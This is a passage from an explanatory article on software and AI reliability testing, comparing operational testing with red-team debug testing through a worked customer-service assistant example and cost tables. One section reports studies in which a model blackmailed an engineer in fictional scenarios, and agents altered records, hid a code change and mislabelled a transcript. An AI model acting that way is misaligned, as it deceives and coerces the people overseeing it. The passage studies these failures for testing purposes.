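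After 5,000 debug tests, the red team has probably found about 99 of the 100 tricks, since its chance of missing each one is 0.999^5,000, or 0.7%. But it has a 95% chance of missing the date problem, so the expected failure probability for ordinary customers is about 9.5 × 10^−4, hardly lower than the initial 10^−3. Fixing the tricks made little difference because all 100 together caused only one failure in a million conversations.

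Five thousand operational tests would probably lead to only one fix, for the dates. They would leave a failure probability of about 8 × 10^−6, less than a hundredth of what the red team left.

Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". The red team would report 99 fixes and look far more productive than the operational testers. Something similar happens in real software. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, whereas fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

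### The same system under attack

The ranking reverses if the user is a fraudster who tries the same things as the red team, and just as often. After operational testing, nearly all the tricks still work, so each try succeeds with a probability of about 100 × 0.001, or 1 in 10. After debug testing, the probability is about 7 in 10,000.

| 5,000 tests of one kind | Regions fixed | Failures per million ordinary conversations | Successes per 10,000 fraudulent tries |
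| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No testing | 0 | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| Debug | about 99 | 951 | 7 |
| Operational | about 1 | 8 | 1,000 |

Testing likely inputs and testing suspect inputs each reduce failures for the people whose inputs resemble the tests, so neither method is better in general. A team that reports a single failure rate leaves out one of these two groups.

The last column counts only the fraudster's first success, but a fraudster who finds a working trick will keep using it. After operational testing, finding a working trick takes about ten tries. After debug testing, there is about an even chance that no trick is left, and if exactly one is left, finding it takes about 1,000 tries. The calculation assumes that fraudsters think like the red team. If a trick never occurs to the red team, its detection rate is zero, so no number of debug tests will find it.

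### When the better method changes

Frankl and colleagues give an example in which the better method depends on the number of tests. A program has 20 failure regions, one with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 19 with rates of 1 in 10,000 each. The debug tester divides the inputs into 20 groups, each containing one region, and runs the same number of tests in each group. A test in the large region's group hits that region 5% of the time, while a test in a small region's group hits that region only once in 100,000.

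With 400 tests, debug testing leaves an expected failure probability of 0.00226, compared with 0.00250 for operational testing. Debug testing is slightly less likely to find any failure (64% against 69%), but the failure it finds is the important one. After about 1,318 tests, both methods leave an expected failure probability of 0.00193. By then both have very probably removed the large region, and only operational testing goes on to remove much of the rest. After 10,000 tests, the expected failure probability is 0.0007 with operational testing and still 0.0019 with debug testing.

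The number of tests also affects how a red team should divide its effort. Suppose one failure occurs in 1 in 1,000 uses and another in 1 in 100,000, and the team can make one test in 100 hit one or the other. By a formula in the same paper, a team with fewer than about 460 tests should look only for the common failure. With 1,000 tests, it should aim about 73% of its hits at the common failure, and with 10,000, about 52%.

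These results are averages, but a company that releases one assistant may get a result far from the average. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) therefore models a whole population of programs. Each program has a 10% chance of containing each of ten large failure regions, and a 90% chance of containing each of 20 small ones. A large region causes a failure in 1 in 500 uses, and a small one in 1 in 50,000. A debug test has a 0.000135 probability of hitting each region present, whether large or small.

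After 16,384 tests, both methods leave the same average failure probability, about 2.6 × 10^−4, but about 10% of the debug-tested programs still contain a large region and practically none of the others do. After twice as many tests, the debug-tested programs have less than a sixth of the average failure probability of the others, yet 1.2% of them contain a large region. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid large regions might reasonably prefer the other method despite its higher average.

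Mixing the two methods works better than using either alone, because operational tests remove the large regions quickly and debug tests are better at finding the small ones. By the same formulas, 4,000 operational tests and 12,384 debug tests leave an average of about 6 × 10^−5, a quarter of what either method leaves when used alone. Fewer than one program in 10,000 then still has a large region.

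### Damage and unnoticed failures

The sums count every failure equally. To include severity, we can multiply each region's term by a weight w_i, such as the average cost of one failure:

Σ w_i × q_i × (1 − d_i)^T

Suppose a misread date costs the shop £5 and a successful trick costs £100. Before testing, misread dates cost an average of 0.5p per ordinary conversation, and all the tricks together cost 0.01p. A successful trick would have to cost £5,000 for accidental tricks to cost as much as misread dates. The shop should therefore fix the tricks mainly because people will use them deliberately, and less because each one is expensive. If a failure could kill someone, its severity alone might be enough reason to fix it.

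If nobody can agree on a price, testers can treat each level of severity separately, as Frankl and colleagues suggest. In Zhao's example, a company accepts a version of its customer-service model for billing disputes only if it is 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a failure of severity 3 or higher, such as disclosing private account details. By the rule of three, about 120 conversations without such a failure would be enough.

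The model also assumes that testers notice every failure. This probably favours operational testing, which needs so many tests that it relies on automated graders, whereas a red teamer usually reads each answer. If the shop's grader detects only one misread date in ten, each operational test finds the problem with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.001. After 5,000 tests, the expected failure probability is then about 6 × 10^−4, roughly 80 times higher than with a perfect grader. Improving the grader may therefore help more than running extra tests.

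### Fixing a test case without fixing the failure

The assumption that each fix removes exactly one failure region is the hardest to defend for a trained model. Developers change a model's behaviour by training it on examples, and they can't predict which other inputs the change will affect.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where the model has a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as blackmailing an engineer. The model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%, and using nearly three times as many of those examples lowered it to about 1%.

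In Frankl and colleagues' terms, training on cases like the test cut the detection rate from 22% to 1%. It did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so a tester who looked only at these scenarios would have wrongly concluded that the failure was almost gone. This can be worse than not fixing anything, because the developer loses a test that used to reveal the problem.

Examples less similar to the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, had a wider effect. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model also had the best overall score in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues still consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a single jailbreak, but they object to doing so when the test represents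 a much broader weakness.

Developers can't assume that a fix will generalise as widely in the next model. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical behavioural training, but the models generalised it into different values because of documents used earlier in their training. New failures can also appear outside the old tests. After reporting substantial progress on its blackmail scenarios, Anthropic explored simulated deployments more broadly and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

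Operational testing is better than red teaming at revealing that a fix is only partial. If retraining corrects half the date mistakes, the other half keep appearing in later samples of ordinary conversations. A red team that reuses the cases the developers trained on will find nothing wrong. The shop should therefore keep whole kinds of attack out of training. If it trains on fake notices in English, it can save the Portuguese ones to check whether the fix generalised.

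Fixes can also cause new failures, which the model rules out. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) retrained a network that reads house numbers in photographs, using pictures that a gradient attack had altered to fool it. After training on 500 such pictures, the network read 93% of ordinary test pictures correctly. After training on 50,000, it was better at resisting altered pictures but read only 64% of ordinary ones correctly.

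### What a test costs

Published cost figures are scarce, and most can't be converted to a cost per test because they come in different units, such as model fees for fuzzing a code library and GPU hours for a jailbreak search. AISI's jailbreak times and FAR.AI's prices measure the time or money spent per *success*, which is more useful. If a debug test costs c_D and an operational test costs c_O, the earlier rule becomes c_D/d < c_O/q. Each side is the average cost of hitting the failure region once, and the tester should choose the method with the lower cost.

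Suppose a red-team attempt costs the shop £2.50 in wages, and replaying and automatically grading a conversation costs 1p. The average cost of one hit is then:

| Failure | Red team | Replay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread dates | £250,000 | £10 |
| One particular refund trick | £2,500 | £1 million |

These prices are invented, but the differences are so large that the choice would survive big errors in them.

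Failures that are easy to find aren't always useful. Huang and colleagues compared three ways of finding pictures that fool a network. The table shows their results for pictures of house numbers, including how the network performed after retraining on 50,000 pictures from each method. "Robustness" is the share of a new set of realistic altered pictures that the retrained network classified correctly.

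| Method | Average computing time | Generated pictures that fooled the network | Robustness after retraining | Accuracy on ordinary pictures after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient attack | 10 seconds | 95% | 70% | 64% |
| Coverage-guided testing | 74 minutes | 1% | 57% | 76% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 4 minutes | 99% | 91% | 81% |

The gradient attack was about 25 times faster than the paper's method, but retraining on its pictures helped less and reduced ordinary accuracy more. The robustness scores may overstate the benefit of the paper's method, because the test pictures were the kind it is designed to find. Coverage-guided testing was the slowest and found the fewest failures, which fits the doubts about neuron coverage.

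Developers also have to pay for fixes. Pizza and Strigini left out the costs of tests and fixes, but thought that including them would favour operational testing, which is easier to automate and needs fewer fixes to reach a given reliability. In the shop's example, the red team's work leads to 99 fixes and the operational tests to one.

### Testing the weak spots that people reach

A tester can also combine the two aims in each test by choosing inputs that are both common and likely to cause failures. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) cites earlier work that took a similar approach to ordinary software, where testers improved reliability by combining operational testing with code coverage.

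For image classifiers, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, proposed a loop of five steps:

1. Estimate the operational profile.
2. Choose starting pictures that are common in use and seem likely to be near a failure.
3. Search around each one for a natural-looking picture that the network gets wrong.
4. Retrain the network on the failures.
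5. Estimate the network's reliability, and repeat from step 2 if it is too low.

*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for the last step. It divides the input space into small cells, estimates how often the classifier is wrong in each, and weights each estimate by how often inputs from that cell occur. The same calculation works for the shop. Suppose 30% of questions are about late parcels, and the assistant fails on one wording in 1,000. Another 1% are about customs duties, and it fails on one wording in ten. Late parcels contribute 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003 to the failure rate and customs duties 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so the next tests should go to customs questions even though they are much less common.

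Huang and colleagues' method carries out steps 2 and 3. Before testing, they use the network's activations or gradients to predict how fragile it is around a picture, and the predictions correlated fairly well with measured fragility (0.56 to 0.79). The pictures they selected came from regions of the data about 3.5 to 12 times as dense as those that random selection drew from. Two older methods, which look for pictures the network is likely to misclassify, favored rarer pictures, from regions at most about half as dense as those that random selection drew from.

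The density in these experiments comes from training data, which may not match real use. Zhao and colleagues note that developers usually collect equal numbers of training pictures for each category, but users don't submit pictures in equal numbers. Research on language models has the same problem. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) simulates operational profiles from public benchmarks, weighting each dataset by its size. According to Zhao, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one of the paper's reading tests and 55.2% on another. The expected score is about 87% if nine tenths of a user's tasks resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, and about 59% if those proportions are reversed.

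When the profile is uncertain, a tester can plan for several plausible ones. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) describes a method that accounts for this uncertainty when choosing each next group of tests. The shop could more simply check whether its choice of tests would change if Christmas questions became ten times as common.

These combined methods still assume ordinary users. Zhao and colleagues left attackers out of their 2021 proposal because attackers' behaviour is hard to describe as a probability distribution, and Zhao's 2026 paper also leaves security to a separate argument. A shop that spent its whole test budget on such a method would miss the refund tricks.

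### Splitting the shop's 5,000 tests

The shop therefore needs separate tests for customers and fraudsters. Suppose for now that both kinds of test cost the same. Each day the shop has 10,000 ordinary conversations, each costing it £5 if the system fails, and ten fraud attempts, each costing it £100 if the fraudster succeeds. The table shows the expected results of splitting the test budget in different ways in the earlier example.

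| Operational tests | Debug tests | Failures per million ordinary conversations | Successes per 10,000 fraudulent tries | Expected daily loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0 | 8 | 1,000 | £100 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 368 | £38 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 80 | 82 | £12 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 353 | 18 | £19 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 951 | 7 | £48 |

The lowest loss comes from about 2,150 operational tests and 2,850 debug tests, but this saves less than £1 a day compared with an even split. If each successful fraud cost twice as much, the best split would move by only about 350 tests. The shop therefore needs only rough estimates of the damage, as long as it doesn't put nearly all its tests into one kind. This assumes that the two problems are about equally hard to find with the right method. If the tricks were ten times as hard to find, the red team would need far more than half the tests to make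 much difference.

At the prices in the cost example, all 5,000 replays would cost £50, the same as 20 red-team attempts, so the shop should run every replay and spend the rest of its money on the red team. If a person had to read every replayed answer, the prices would be much closer, and the shop would again have to weigh replays against red-team attempts.

The order of the tests doesn't change the model's result, but the shop has reasons to run some replays at the beginning and some at the end. Early replays find the most common failures quickly. Replays after the last fix show whether retraining has damaged ordinary conversations, and only those count towards an estimate of the final version's failure rate. If the shop saves 1,000 replays for this and none fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 failures in 1,000 conversations, which is far higher than the 80 in a million the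 model predicts for an even split.
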